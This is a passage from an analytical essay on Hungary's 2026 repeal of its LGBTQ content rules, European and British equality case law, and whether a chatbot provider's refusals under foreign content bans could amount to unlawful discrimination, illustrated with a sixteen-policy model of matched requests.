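Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026, nine days before the judgment, but remained in office until May. XpatLoop's *Outgoing Orbán Refuses to Comply with CJEU Ruling on Child Protection Act* (2026) reports that he told Hungary's president in a letter dated 30 April that the government would not implement the ruling, because the court had "clearly made a political decision". In Magyar Nemzet's *Child Protection Law Case Sends a Message to Hungary’s New Government* (2026), László Dornfeld, an analyst at the Center for Fundamental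 Rights in Budapest, similarly argued that the ruling's timing and substance signalled to the incoming government what Brussels expected of it. But the case had been pending for more than three years, and the Advocate General had reached the same conclusion as the court ten months before the election.

The more serious legal objection concerns Article 2, which is broadly worded. The EU treaties already provide a political procedure, in Article 7, by which governments can act against a member that breaches the Union's values. If judges can also enforce Article 2 directly, a critic may reasonably ask which national laws they could not rule against. The court answers by describing the Hungarian provisions as a coordinated series of discriminatory measures whose breach was manifest and particularly serious. Those qualifiers narrow the precedent, though later judges will decide by how much. Even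 if the objection is right, the law still breaches EU law, because the findings on services and Charter rights do not depend on Article 2.

Hungary also relied on its national identity, which the treaties oblige the Union to respect. The judges replied that a state can't invoke its identity to justify a law that breaches the common values it accepted on joining. Someone who thinks a nation's voters should decide its sexual morality will find this circular, since the dispute is over what those common values require. But it is hard to tell what Hungarian voters want. In the government's 2022 child protection referendum, some 3.6 to 3.7 million people gave the answers it wanted, according to Origo's *Magyar Péter szigorításról beszél, a külföldi sajtó az LMBTQ-korlátozások eltörlését ünnepli* (2026), but too few people cast valid votes for the result to count.

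The court also rejected the argument from parental rights. It recognised the right but held that it could not justify an interference of this kind. A mother who believes that marriage is only for a man and a woman can still teach her children so, but she can't obtain a law that keeps everyone else's children from seeing the alternative.

### The repeal of October 2026

The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, leads the centre-right Tisza party and had said little about LGBTQ rights during the campaign. His government submitted a bill on 14 September 2026, and parliament passed it on 13 October by 139 votes to 51. Fidesz, its Christian Democratic allies and the far-right Mi Hazánk party voted against it. Magyar presented the bill as tightening child protection regardless of sexual orientation, but he also said in an interview that his government had made the changes that the European court's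 judgment required.

The adopted act cannot take effect until Hungary's president signs it and the gazette publishes it. Reports of the vote, including Benics (2026), in *Elfogadták az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt*, give no starting date. Some campaigners and newspapers wrote as if the change were immediate. Delo's *Madžarski poslanci odpravili LGBTQ določbe zakona o »zaščiti mladoletnikov«*, for example, reported that shops would no longer have to wrap books in foil. The exact date matters less than usual because a member state must comply with a Court of Justice judgment without delay, and Hungarian courts must already set aside national rules that conflict with EU law.

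The bill's new "seriously impair" test extends to a child's moral development. *Benyújtotta a kormány a gyermekek jogainak és biztonságának megerősítését célzó törvényjavaslatot* (Ancsy, 2026) lists the content it covers, including pornography, sexual content unsuited to a child's age, gratuitous depictions of sexuality, and content that promotes sexual violence or exploitation. The government described the rules as technology-neutral and designed for digital risks as well, so a chatbot provider should not assume they apply only to television.

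Several other restrictions survived the vote.

| Hungarian rule | Position after the vote of 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Portrayal" and "promotion" tests in the child protection, media, advertising and education laws | Parliament voted to remove them |
| Section 5/A of the Family Protection Act, a similar restriction on content for children | Probably still stands |
| Assembly law of 2025 | Still refers to section 6/A, which now has new wording |
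| Child's right to an identity matching sex at birth | Unchanged |
| 2020 rule against changing name and sex in official documents | Unchanged |
| Restrictions that effectively prevent same-sex couples from adopting | Unchanged, though Magyar has promised reform |
| Constitutional clause of 2025 that "Human beings shall be male or female" | Unchanged |

It is uncertain whether the Family Protection Act still bans LGBTQ content. Human Rights Watch warned in September, in *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LBGT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026), that the bill did not change section 5/A of the Act. Tamás Dombos of the Háttér Society, a Hungarian LGBTQ group, said after the vote that most of the bill's problems had been fixed. But the package parliament adopted still amended six laws, and the six in the original bill did not include the Family Protection Act. A company's lawyer would want to read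 section 5/A before concluding that Hungary no longer has an LGBTQ content ban.

Parliament did not amend the assembly law, but the law takes its content from section 6/A, so rewriting that section should have removed most of the law's force against Pride. The government had already allowed Budapest Pride to go ahead in June. A future government could still argue that a march seriously impairs children's moral development. The 2025 constitutional amendments would strengthen that argument, since they put the child's right to protection above every fundamental right except the right to life.

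Opponents of the repeal have noticed the same ambiguity. Áron Giró-Szász, a lawyer who heads the conservative Axióma centre, complains in Origo's *Gyermekvédelmi törvény* (2026) that parliament has replaced clear limits with an uncertain general rule, and that only the constitution's Christian values now guide its interpretation. He also asks why the government had to delete the old bans to fight sexual exploitation, a question the Court of Justice has answered. His point about vagueness is fair, but the old law was also unclear. Metro Weekly notes that it defined "promotion" poorly and that officials read the term broadly.

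### What the European Court of Human Rights has decided

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU, had rejected the reasoning behind these bans before the judgment in the Hungarian case. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe.

*Bayev and Others v. Russia* (2017) concerned demonstrations by three activists. In 2009 Nikolay Bayev stood outside a secondary school in Ryazan with banners saying that homosexuality was normal and that he was proud of his own. A court fined him 1,500 roubles under the regional propaganda law. The other two demonstrated outside a children's library in Arkhangelsk, and one of them also demonstrated outside the St Petersburg city administration. Russia argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the laws protected morals, health and the rights of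 minors.

The judges rejected all three justifications by six votes to one. On morals, they held that a minority's Convention rights can't depend on the majority's acceptance, and they saw no reason to regard gay people as opposed to the family when many of them wanted to marry and become parents. On health, they thought that suppressing information about sexuality was more likely to spread disease than to prevent it. On minors, they found that Russia had neither explained how a child could be enticed into homosexuality nor supplied scientific evidence that this could happen. They found that Russia had violated freedom of expression and the prohibition of discrimination, and concluded that such laws reinforce stigma and encourage homophobia.

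*Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023) was a harder case than Bayev's because it involved a book written for children, while his banners were aimed at anyone who walked past the school. Neringa Dangvydė Macatė's *Amber Heart* contained six fairy tales for nine- and ten-year-olds, two of which included same-sex marriages. Her publisher, a public university, suspended distribution in 2014 after complaints and resumed it a year later with a label warning that the book could harm children under 14. Lithuanian law at the time treated information as harmful if it encouraged a concept of marriage or family different from the one in the country's constitution and civil code.

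Lithuania's government argued that some passages were sexually explicit, pointing to one in which a princess and a shoemaker's daughter sleep in each other's arms after their wedding. The seventeen judges of the Grand Chamber could not see how that was explicit, and held unanimously that Lithuania had violated the author's freedom of expression. A state has no legitimate aim when it restricts children's access to information about same-sex relationships only because of sexual orientation, with no other reason to think the information unsuitable.

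The two courts reach similar conclusions for different reasons. The Luxembourg court said that child protection could not justify Hungary's rule because the rule destroyed the essence of equal treatment. The Strasbourg court said that Lithuania's restriction did not pursue a legitimate form of child protection. Both rulings leave states free to restrict explicit material. The Strasbourg ruling rests only on free expression because the judges voted twelve to five not to examine discrimination separately.

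The practical effect depends on the state. Lithuania's Constitutional Court struck down the provision in December 2024. Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022, three months before it extended its ban to adults, so nobody can challenge that extension at the European Court of Human Rights.

### Limits on states and duties on companies

Every judgment so far concerns a right against the state. Macatė could take her case to the European Court of Human Rights because her publisher was a public body, whose decisions counted as Lithuania's. If a private publisher had rejected the fairy tales because it disliked the weddings in them, the judgment would not have obliged it to print them. The Convention can require a state to protect people from each other, but the claim is still against the state. In 2020, for example, the court ruled against Lithuania, not the commenters, for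 refusing to investigate hateful comments beneath a photograph of two men kissing.

Any duty on private parties to serve people equally has to come from other law, and EU law imposes only a partial one. EU directives prohibit discrimination in goods and services on grounds of race (2000) and sex (2004), but they prohibit discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation only in employment (2000). In 2008 the Commission proposed extending that protection to goods and services. The proposal needs the agreement of every member state, and governments were still deadlocked over it at the end of 2025.

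In 2017 a freelance editor for Polish public television published a Christmas music video with his partner that promoted tolerance of same-sex couples, and the broadcaster stopped giving him work. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the employment directive covers self-employed people like him, and that a company's freedom to choose its contractors does not exempt it. The directive covers only work, so it would not have protected him if a private chatbot had refused to help him write the song.

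National law often prohibits businesses from discriminating against LGBTQ customers. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act of 2006 bans discrimination based on sexual identity in everyday transactions that businesses make with large numbers of customers. Hungary's equal treatment act of 2003 lists sexual orientation and gender identity as protected characteristics and applies to businesses that offer contracts to the public. For five years, Hungarian law contained both this duty not to discriminate against LGBTQ customers and a ban on LGBTQ content.

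### American law and its limit

US federal law has a similar gap. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in hotels, restaurants and other "public accommodations" based on race, colour, religion or national origin, but not sex or sexual orientation. More than twenty states and many cities include sexual orientation in their own laws. New York City's human rights law is among the broadest because it covers providers of any kind of service as well as physical places.

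In December 2018 the blogging platform Tumblr banned adult content and began removing it with software that also flagged many permitted posts. The New York City Commission on Human Rights investigated under the city's anti-discrimination law whether the ban disproportionately affected LGBTQ users. In a settlement announced in February 2022, Tumblr agreed to revise its appeals process, train its moderators, hire an expert to look for bias in its moderation algorithms, and review old cases in which users had successfully appealed.

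Tumblr's rule covered nudity and sex without mentioning orientation, so the case is a warning to any provider whose filter for sexual content mistakenly removes harmless gay content. It is weaker as legal authority because Tumblr settled, so no judge decided whether the filter was discriminatory, and the settlement binds nobody else. The case also involved removing users' own posts, which differs from a chatbot refusing to write something new.

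Lorie Smith, a website designer in Colorado, wanted to start making wedding websites, but not for same-sex weddings, which she opposes on religious grounds. Colorado's anti-discrimination law covers sexual orientation, but the US Supreme Court held six to three in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) that the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevented the state from compelling her to create designs expressing a message she disagreed with.

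Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion relied on facts both sides had accepted. Smith would work with gay clients on other projects, and each wedding site would be an original, customised piece of expression and partly her own speech. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the court had, for the first time, given a business open to the public a constitutional right to refuse members of a protected class. The majority said states could still enforce their laws against the many businesses that sell nothing expressive.

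A chatbot doesn't fit easily into either category. A wedding toast is expressive, and an AI company could argue that its system's text is the company's speech. But Smith planned to design each site herself in line with her beliefs, while nobody at the AI company reads Anna's toast or has an opinion about her marriage. A company that refuses because of Russian law would also struggle to name the message it disagrees with. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that Character.AI's output was speech.

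Different courts have relied on free expression to protect both Macatė, whose state wanted to keep her stories from children, and Smith, whose state wanted her to serve all couples alike. An AI provider may rely on it to resist both a content ban and a duty to write.

### Could a chatbot's refusal be unlawful in Great Britain?

No court anywhere appears to have decided whether a chatbot's refusal to write about a same-sex couple is unlawful discrimination. Great Britain is still a good place to test the question, because its statute is fairly clear and its highest court has ruled both for and against discrimination claims.

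Section 29 of the Equality Act 2010 forbids anyone who provides a service to the public, "for payment or not", from discriminating by refusing someone that service, so it covers free chatbots as well as paid ones. The duty also extends to the quality of the service. A provider could breach it if its chatbot writes a curt two-line toast for a same-sex couple but a full page for other couples. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sexual orientation. A business can't justify direct discrimination on this ground by showing that it had a good reason.

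Suppose Anna lives in Leeds and uses a chatbot from a company in London. The company has programmed it to refuse to write anything that presents a same-sex relationship favourably, because it wants one rule that also complies with Russian law. The chatbot refuses to write a toast for Anna's wedding to Petra but writes one for a female colleague who is marrying a man.

*Bull v Hall* (2013) is the case that most helps Anna. The owners of a Cornish hotel let double rooms only to married heterosexual couples and turned away two men in a civil partnership. They said they objected to sex outside marriage, not to gay people. The Supreme Court found unlawful discrimination, and a majority of three to two held that it was direct. Same-sex couples could not marry in Britain at the time, so none could pass the owners' test, just as none can pass the chatbot's.

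The company would rely on *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), from Northern Ireland, where similar regulations apply. Gareth Lee ordered a cake with the slogan "Support Gay Marriage", and the bakery's Christian owners refused to make it. The Supreme Court unanimously found no discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation. The bakers objected to the message and would have refused it to a heterosexual customer too, while a gay customer could have bought any other cake. The company could similarly claim that its chatbot serves Anna every day and refuses a particular kind of text to everybody.

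The comparison with *Ashers* is weaker than it looks, though the defence is respectable. Lee's slogan supported one side of a political debate, and people of any orientation could agree with it. A toast to Anna and Petra is about two particular women and their wedding, so the text is much harder to separate from the orientation of the person requesting it. The court also wanted to avoid forcing the bakers to express a belief they profoundly rejected. A company that would willingly sell the toast if Russian law allowed it has no such belief to protect, and commercial convenience does not excuse direct discrimination.

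The company could not easily blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own misleading answer about fares. That decision doesn't bind British judges, but they are unlikely to let a company disown a rule it wrote itself.

Anna would therefore have a good and probably winning claim if she could prove the rule. Discrimination would be harder to prove if there were no written rule. Training may have given the model a tendency to refuse that nobody intended, and the same prompt may produce a toast one day and a refusal the next. Her lawyer could run each request in the matched pair a hundred times. Forty refusals for Anna and Petra against one for Anna and Peter would be strong evidence. Once a claimant has shown facts from which a court could infer discrimination,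 the Equality Act requires the provider to prove that there was none.

Her position would be weaker if she were a novelist asking for a love story about two invented women. The refusal would be based on the characters' orientation rather than hers, and the chatbot would refuse a straight novelist too, which brings the case closer to *Ashers*. She could still argue *indirect discrimination*, which occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Lesbian writers presumably ask for such stories more often than other people do. The company can justify indirect discrimination if it shows that its rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Complying with Russian law in Russia might be such an aim, but refusing a novelist in Leeds would be hard to call proportionate if the company could have limited the rule to users in Russia.

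## Why one worldwide rule cannot satisfy every law

The London company that refuses Anna's toast because of a Russian law may have nothing against her marriage. It wanted one rule that would be lawful everywhere, and combining every country's prohibitions seemed a cautious way to get it. That method works for pork and onions but can fail for LGBTQ content, because a ban restricts individual answers, while an equal-treatment rule restricts how answers may differ from one another.

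### Judging one answer and comparing two

An official only has to read a bedtime story about two princes to tell whether it breaks a content ban. A provider can obey any number of such bans at once by refusing every request, because each new ban only adds to the answers its chatbot must not give.

To check for equal treatment, the official has to compare responses to different requests. If a chatbot refuses to write a wedding toast for Anna and Petra, it may refuse all wedding toasts or only those for two women, so the official also has to check whether it would write one for Anna and Peter. The equal-treatment rule therefore applies to the provider's *policy*, its complete plan for which requests to answer and which to refuse.

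Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a hyperproperty, because it relates several runs of a program to each other. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) points out that some hyperproperties refer to runs that the system will never produce. Similarly, one request in a matched pair is often missing, as when Anna asks about Petra and nobody sends the version with Peter. Britain's Equality Act allows for this by comparing how a provider treats a customer with how it "treats or would treat others". A tester can also create the missing request. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* did this by filling 800 prompt templates with the names of 41 groups, which made 32,800 prompts.

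An output filter that reads one answer at a time can enforce a ban but not equal treatment, because it has nothing to compare the answer with. Gupta and Henzinger (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, propose software that watches a deployed model and raises an alarm when two similar past inputs have led to dissimilar outputs. By then, one user has already received the worse answer. A provider also can't always avoid a violation by stopping the system. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) gives the example of privacy rules, where shutting a system down to prevent a leak may itself reveal information to an attacker. Similarly, a chatbot that stops only when Anna mentions Petra treats her unequally by stopping.

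Machine-learning researchers have a formula for treating similar cases alike, known as individual fairness. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states it, following Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, as

d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′)

In the original, x and x′ are two people and f(x) and f(x′) are a model's predictions about them, but x and x′ can equally be two requests, and f(x) and f(x′) the chatbot's replies. One d measures the distance between the replies, the other measures the distance between the requests, and L is a positive constant. The replies may differ only in proportion to the difference between the requests, so if the requests are at distance zero, the replies must be the same.

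The formula doesn't specify how far apart two requests are. Someone who regards Anna's marriage to Petra as equivalent to a marriage to Peter will put the two toasts at distance zero. Russia's legislature, which treats the idea that such relationships are socially equivalent as a distortion, would put them far apart, and the formula would then permit different replies. A chatbot that gives every request the same refusal satisfies the formula whatever distances anyone chooses, because the left-hand side is always zero.

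### Sixteen policies for four requests

Suppose a chatbot receives only four requests, in two matched pairs. In the first pair, one request is for a bedtime story in which a prince marries a princess, and the other is for the same story with a prince marrying a prince. In the second pair, a man asks how to avoid a sexually transmitted infection with a new partner, who is a girlfriend in one request and a boyfriend in the other. The provider can answer or refuse each request, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible policies.

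A ban on LGBTQ content requires the provider to refuse the story about two princes and the question about the boyfriend. The provider may still answer or refuse each of the other two requests, the princess story and the girlfriend question, which leaves four possible policies. If the law also requires the provider to treat the two stories alike and the two questions alike, the only policy left is to refuse all four requests.

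Now add a duty to answer the question about the girlfriend. The last policy breaks it, so no lawful policy is left.

| Rules in force | Policies left | What the provider may do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | Anything |
| Ban | 4 | Refuse both same-sex versions and decide freely on the others |
| Equal treatment | 4 | Answer both or neither in each pair |
| Ban and equal treatment | 1 | Refuse all four |
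| Ban and a duty to answer the girlfriend question | 2 | Answer that question, refuse both same-sex versions and decide freely on the princess story |
| Equal treatment and the same duty | 2 | Answer both health questions, and both stories or neither |
| Ban, equal treatment and the duty | 0 | Nothing |

The provider can obey any two of these three rules, but not all three. The ban requires it to refuse the boyfriend question, equal treatment then requires it to refuse the girlfriend question too, and the duty requires it to answer the girlfriend question. A duty to answer the boyfriend question would contradict the ban even without the equal treatment rule.

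Adding more requests doesn't give the provider more ways to satisfy both requirements. With ten matched pairs, there are 1,048,576 possible policies, and the ban allows 1,024 of them. Only one of those, refusing every request, also provides equal treatment.

A real chatbot may answer a request one day and refuse the same request the next, but the contradiction remains even when the rules are stated as percentages. Suppose the authorities tolerate some errors, so that the chatbot may answer the boyfriend question up to 1 per cent of the time and must answer the girlfriend question at least 95 per cent of the time. The rates then differ by at least 94 percentage points, and an equal-treatment test that allowed that gap would allow almost any difference in treatment.

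An answer between full help and refusal is more promising. The chatbot could tell both men to use condoms and get tested, without mentioning anyone's sex. Where a ban covers only promotion and permits neutral information, this answer may satisfy the ban, equal treatment and the duty together. It won't help where the ban covers any portrayal of same-sex relationships. It also won't help when good advice depends on the partner's sex, because the provider would then have to make both answers vague to keep them equal.

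### What it takes to produce a collision

The ban and equal treatment are hard to combine, but they don't contradict each other. Someone who claims that an AI provider can't obey both has to defend a third premise. That premise can be a duty to answer, as in the example, or a finding that silence about LGBTQ people stigmatises them even when the chatbot is equally silent about everybody else. A court that made this finding would rule out refusing everything, which is the only policy that satisfies both the ban and equal treatment.

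A collision is the legal version of what philosophers call a prohibition dilemma, in which every feasible action is forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* distinguishes these from obligation dilemmas, in which someone must do each of two things but can't do both. Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, argues that prohibition dilemmas are much harder to prove conceptually impossible than obligation dilemmas. A provider's lawyers therefore shouldn't assume that some lawful option must exist.

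A provider needs to know whether it has a lawful policy for the requests people actually send, and proving that the laws are consistent in the philosopher Ruth Marcus's sense would not tell it. Marcus suggested calling a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The ban, equal treatment and the duty to answer pass that test because there is a possible world in which nobody asks a chatbot about sexual health. To show why this kind of consistency doesn't help, the encyclopedia gives the example of a defence lawyer who must keep her client's confidences and also tell the court about his perjury. Her duties are consistent because there is a possible world in which clients never commit perjury, but she still can't fulfil both when her client does.

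The duty to answer is the hardest premise to establish. Equality statutes generally regulate how a business treats its customers, not what it sells, so a bookshop doesn't have to stock romance novels. A duty could come from elsewhere, such as a health service's contract for a chatbot that answers patients' questions, or a statute that requires a public clinic to inform everyone who asks. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot will often have no duty to write a bedtime story, and perhaps none to answer a health question.

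Where people have only a liberty to write or read about same-sex couples, the provider is even further from facing conflicting laws. A liberty doesn't prohibit the provider from doing anything, so it rules out no policy. Applying every jurisdiction's prohibitions worldwide would not violate that liberty, but it would restrict more content than the law requires.

International lawyers disagree about whether a ban and a permission can conflict. On the narrow definition, two norms conflict only when it is impossible to comply with both. Vranes (2006), in *The Definition of 'Norm Conflict' in International Law and Legal Theory*, objects that this leaves out clashes between a permission and a command or prohibition. In practice, lawyers often don't treat such clashes as conflicts. The Lieber Institute's *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law* gives an example from the laws of war.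 One body of law forbids a state to attack another, and a second permits a warring party to use force even if its war is illegal, but hardly anyone regards the two as conflicting.

The narrow definition suits a compliance officer, who wants to know whether the company can avoid breaking the law. Vranes's definition better suits a novelist who loses her chatbot's help because of another country's law. Her permission to write the story has become less useful to her, though nobody has broken a rule.

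### What equal refusal costs users

The only policy that satisfies both the ban and equal treatment is to refuse equivalent portrayals of same-sex and opposite-sex couples alike. A cautious provider that adopted this policy would have to refuse far more than it probably expects. A ban on portrayal can cover a scene of two fathers at breakfast, so equal treatment would require the provider to refuse the same scene with a mother and father. It would also have to refuse *Cinderella* and any story in which a child has two parents.

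It would also have to refuse requests that don't mention anyone's orientation. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) examined love stories that a model wrote about a nurse. With the basic prompt, the model almost always called the nurse Sarah and paired her with a man called Marcus. When the prompt made the nurse male, most of the stories still gave him a female partner, and only a minority were explicitly about a same-sex couple. A chatbot that refuses whenever a user specifies the sexes of a couple, but writes a love story when the user doesn't, will therefore keep writing about couples made up of a man and a woman. Comparing its refusals across matched pairs of requests would not reveal this imbalance.

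Refusing health questions does more damage than refusing stories. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) sorted exchanges with a Nepali-language health chatbot into 32 topics. The most common was menstruation, at about 13 per cent, followed by sex at about 12 per cent; contraceptives made up 8 per cent. A provider could keep answering questions about menstruation, which seldom depend on who a woman's partner is. Questions about sex and contraceptives very often do, so refusing them equally for gay and straight users would leave many of the heterosexual majority's questions unanswered too.

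*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) describes women who often made health decisions based only on what a chatbot told them. They also worried that chatbots might censor information about abortion and contraception in some American states. Relying on a chatbot alone is risky, and a chatbot provider might refuse to answer for that reason. But refusing to answer doesn't ensure that anyone sees a doctor, and some of the people who ask have no doctor to go to.

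Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on relationships, mental health and sexual health. Several LGBTQ+ respondents said they had asked a chatbot, or would ask one, because they had nobody else to ask. One lesbian respondent in a rural, religious area was considering whether she was non-binary and said she would feel more comfortable asking a chatbot than a person who might be biased. Another respondent, while still in the closet, had asked how sexual orientation might change after transition. A man said he had no access to professional medical help. If a chatbot refuses to answer such questions for everyone, these people lose more than someone with a family doctor and sympathetic friends.

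The survey doesn't show that LGBTQ+ people as a group would lose more. Averaged over 15 situations, its LGBTQ+ respondents were about 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot, but the estimate is also compatible with no difference. The sample was small, the researchers recruited it through a paid survey platform, and only 13 respondents were not LGBTQ+. A claimant arguing that equal refusal is indirect discrimination would need better data.

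### Whether equal refusal is really equal

The closest judicial test of equal refusal is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). Jackson, Mississippi, had segregated public pools, and in the 1960s it closed them rather than let Black and white residents swim together. Black residents sued, and the Court upheld the closure by five votes to four.

The U.S. Supreme Court majority reasoned much as the provider would. It held that the city could lawfully refuse everyone equally, since neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress imposed an "affirmative duty" on a state to operate swimming pools. The city was no longer admitting white swimmers while turning Black swimmers away, because it admitted nobody. The residents argued that the city had acted out of hostility to integration, but the majority declined to strike down a law solely because of the motives of the people who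 passed it.

Each dissent supplies a version of the missing premise. According to Time's *The Nation One Step Back*, Justice Byron White had "little doubt" that the closures were an official pronouncement that Black people were "somehow unfit to swim with whites". In his view, the city demeaned one group by closing the pools to all. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected to the majority's reliance on the closure's equal effect, because the right to equal protection belongs to each person. By that reasoning, the city wronged a Black child by closing the pools rather than letting her swim with white children, even though the white children couldn't swim either.

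White residents could still swim, because the local YMCA took back a pool it had leased to the city and ran it for whites only, Time reports. A chatbot that refuses to tell any stories about couples may also affect people unequally. A child who uses it will still meet princes and princesses in nearly every other fairy tale, but may never come across a couple made up of two princes. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (2024) warns that models which fail to recognise same-gender couples could reduce those couples' social visibility. The EU's Court of Justice treated social invisibility as part of the harm done by Hungary's law.

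*Palmer* is weak authority for a provider today, because it was a narrow decision about a city's duties under the American constitution and later American decisions gave discriminatory purpose more weight. The majority's argument is still likely to succeed under a statute that compares one customer with another. In Britain, Anna would struggle to show that the company treated her less favourably if it also refused to write a toast for her colleague and the colleague's future husband. Her case would be stronger if she had an internal memo showing that the company refused the colleague only to protect its refusal of couples like Anna and Petra. Even then she might not win, because she would have to point to someone whom the company treated, or would have treated, better.

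Levelling down is philosophers' term for equality achieved by making people worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that researchers who measure fairness by equality alone have drifted into it, and that their methods cause avoidable harm to everyone involved. It illustrates the objection with a boat whose passengers all die because nobody is thrown overboard. If the point of equality law is that gay customers should be able to buy a toast, book a room and get medical advice as other people do, equal refusal defeats it, because nobody then gets the toast or the advice. If the point is only that no business should single out gay customers, equal refusal comes closer to meeting it, but the company still chose what to withhold from everyone by looking at what Russia forbids people to say about same-sex couples.

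Judges have also disagreed about whether a company complies with two laws if it can do so only by giving up the business. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* (2013), state law required a generic drug's maker to make it safer by changing the drug or its warning label, and federal law forbade both changes. A lower court had held that the company could obey both laws by not selling the drug. The majority rejected this because almost no legal duties would conflict if ceasing to act counted as compliance. It cited an older example in which one rule bans avocados with more than 7 per cent oil and another bans those with less than 8 per cent. A grower could satisfy both rules by selling no avocados, but the Court had called it impossible to comply with both.

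Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that compliance was not literally impossible because the company could leave the state or pay damages. In the 16-policy example, Breyer would count one policy as lawful under both the ban and the equal treatment rule, while the majority might well count none. The ruling settles only when American federal law displaces state law, so it gives a provider no defence against a Russian fine or a British claim. But the majority's instinct is sound for practical purposes, because a chatbot that complies by refusing everything has little use as a chatbot.

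### Forbidding only what every country forbids

A provider could instead adopt only the rules that every jurisdiction shares. Unlike a union of prohibitions, this set shrinks with each country the provider adds. That removes the contradiction, but only by removing the rules on both sides. Most of the 193 UN member states have no LGBTQ content ban, and many lack broad protection from discrimination based on sexual orientation, so the shared rules would include neither the ban nor a requirement of equal treatment. In the example, all 16 policies are available again.

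Those 16 policies include answering everything, which breaks the ban where it applies, and refusing only the same-sex versions, which breaks equality law where that applies. They also include writing the story about two princes but refusing the one about a prince and a princess, which would break both countries' rules. Comparing the two lists of rules doesn't reveal this overlap, because the two countries object to the policy for different reasons.

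The shared rules would still be of some use. They would probably prohibit material showing the sexual abuse of children, for example. But a provider can follow a consistent set of rules and still break the law in every country where it operates. A Moscow court won't excuse a story about two princes just because Canada permits it, and a British judge won't excuse a discriminatory refusal just because dozens of other states have no equality statute.

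### Rules that vary by country

The contradiction came from applying laws made for different places to every user at once, and the provider can avoid it by deciding separately for each country. Suppose one country has the ban, and another requires equal treatment and an answer to the question about the girlfriend. With four requests in each country, the provider makes eight yes-or-no decisions, so it has 256 possible policies. The ban allows four ways of behaving in the first country, and the other two rules allow two in the second. The provider can combine these freely, so eight policies obey all the laws in both countries, but none of the eight has it behave identically in both.

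The philosopher Alan Donagan took a similar approach in ethics. He held that moral rules are absolute and explained apparent exceptions by saying that each rule contains unstated conditions. The provider's rule would change in the same way, from "refuse the story about two princes" to "refuse it if the user is in a country that bans it". Two rules can't conflict if no user ever meets the conditions of both.

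If a provider follows local law, its rule about LGBTQ content is no longer universal. A mother in Toronto gets the story about two princes, but a mother in Moscow who typed the same words doesn't. The provider can still state one worldwide principle, such as "follow the law where the user is", but that principle expresses no moral view about the story and doesn't make the outcome fair to the mother in Moscow. Canadian equality law doesn't help her, because it covers comparisons only between customers whom Canadian law protects.

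Finding out where users are is difficult, and country-specific rules also depend on each user falling under only one country's law at a time. If Russia applied its ban to whatever its citizens read abroad, a single request from a Russian student in Leeds would fall under both Russian and British law. A country's own laws can also conflict, as Hungary's content ban could with its equal treatment act, so a provider that knew its user was in Budapest still had to work out which rule prevailed. In Hungary's case, EU law ranked above the ban. No court or legislature has that kind of authority over both Russia and Britain, so a provider whose user fell under both countries' laws would have to decide which of them to break.

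## Sex education and sexual frankness

A provider that has to treat a story about two princes differently in Moscow and Toronto can often keep a single rule for sexually explicit stories. Its chatbot can refuse to write graphic love scenes for teenagers, whether the characters are a man and a woman or two men. This rule treats both couples equally, and hardly any legal system gives teenagers a right to such scenes.

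One country may bar explicit material until eighteen, another until sixteen, and a third may restrict violence more than nudity. A provider that adopts the strictest rule on every point will refuse a seventeen-year-old a scene that his own country would let him read. That is over-restriction, but the provider can always stay within the law by refusing. The EU's Court of Justice left room for national rules like these when it remarked that states can protect minors without discriminating.

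A statute can conflict with a right protected elsewhere if it counts homosexuality itself as sexual or harmful, because it then treats requests differently depending on whether the people in them are gay. A conflict can also arise when frank information protects someone's health and a school, clinic or public authority has a duty to give it to the person asking.

### Compulsory lessons and their limits

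Many governments that want to keep pornography from children disagree about whether schools should teach those children to use condoms. The *International technical guidance on sexuality education* (2018), published by UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, recommends teaching from age five to eighteen and beyond, on subjects that include relationships, gender, staying safe from violence, and sexual and reproductive health. The guidance draws on 22 systematic reviews and 77 randomised trials, and concludes that sexuality education does not increase sexual activity or risk-taking. Governments are not legally required to follow it.

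European human rights law lets a state make sex education compulsory. Denmark did so in response to a rise in unwanted pregnancies and abortions, according to *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark*, a case summary by the children's rights network CRIN. Three couples wanted their children excused, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled against them by six votes to one in the *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen Case* (1976). A state may set the curriculum, but it must present the information in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and must not indoctrinate. The judges also took into account that Denmark heavily subsidised private schools, which gave the parents an alternative.

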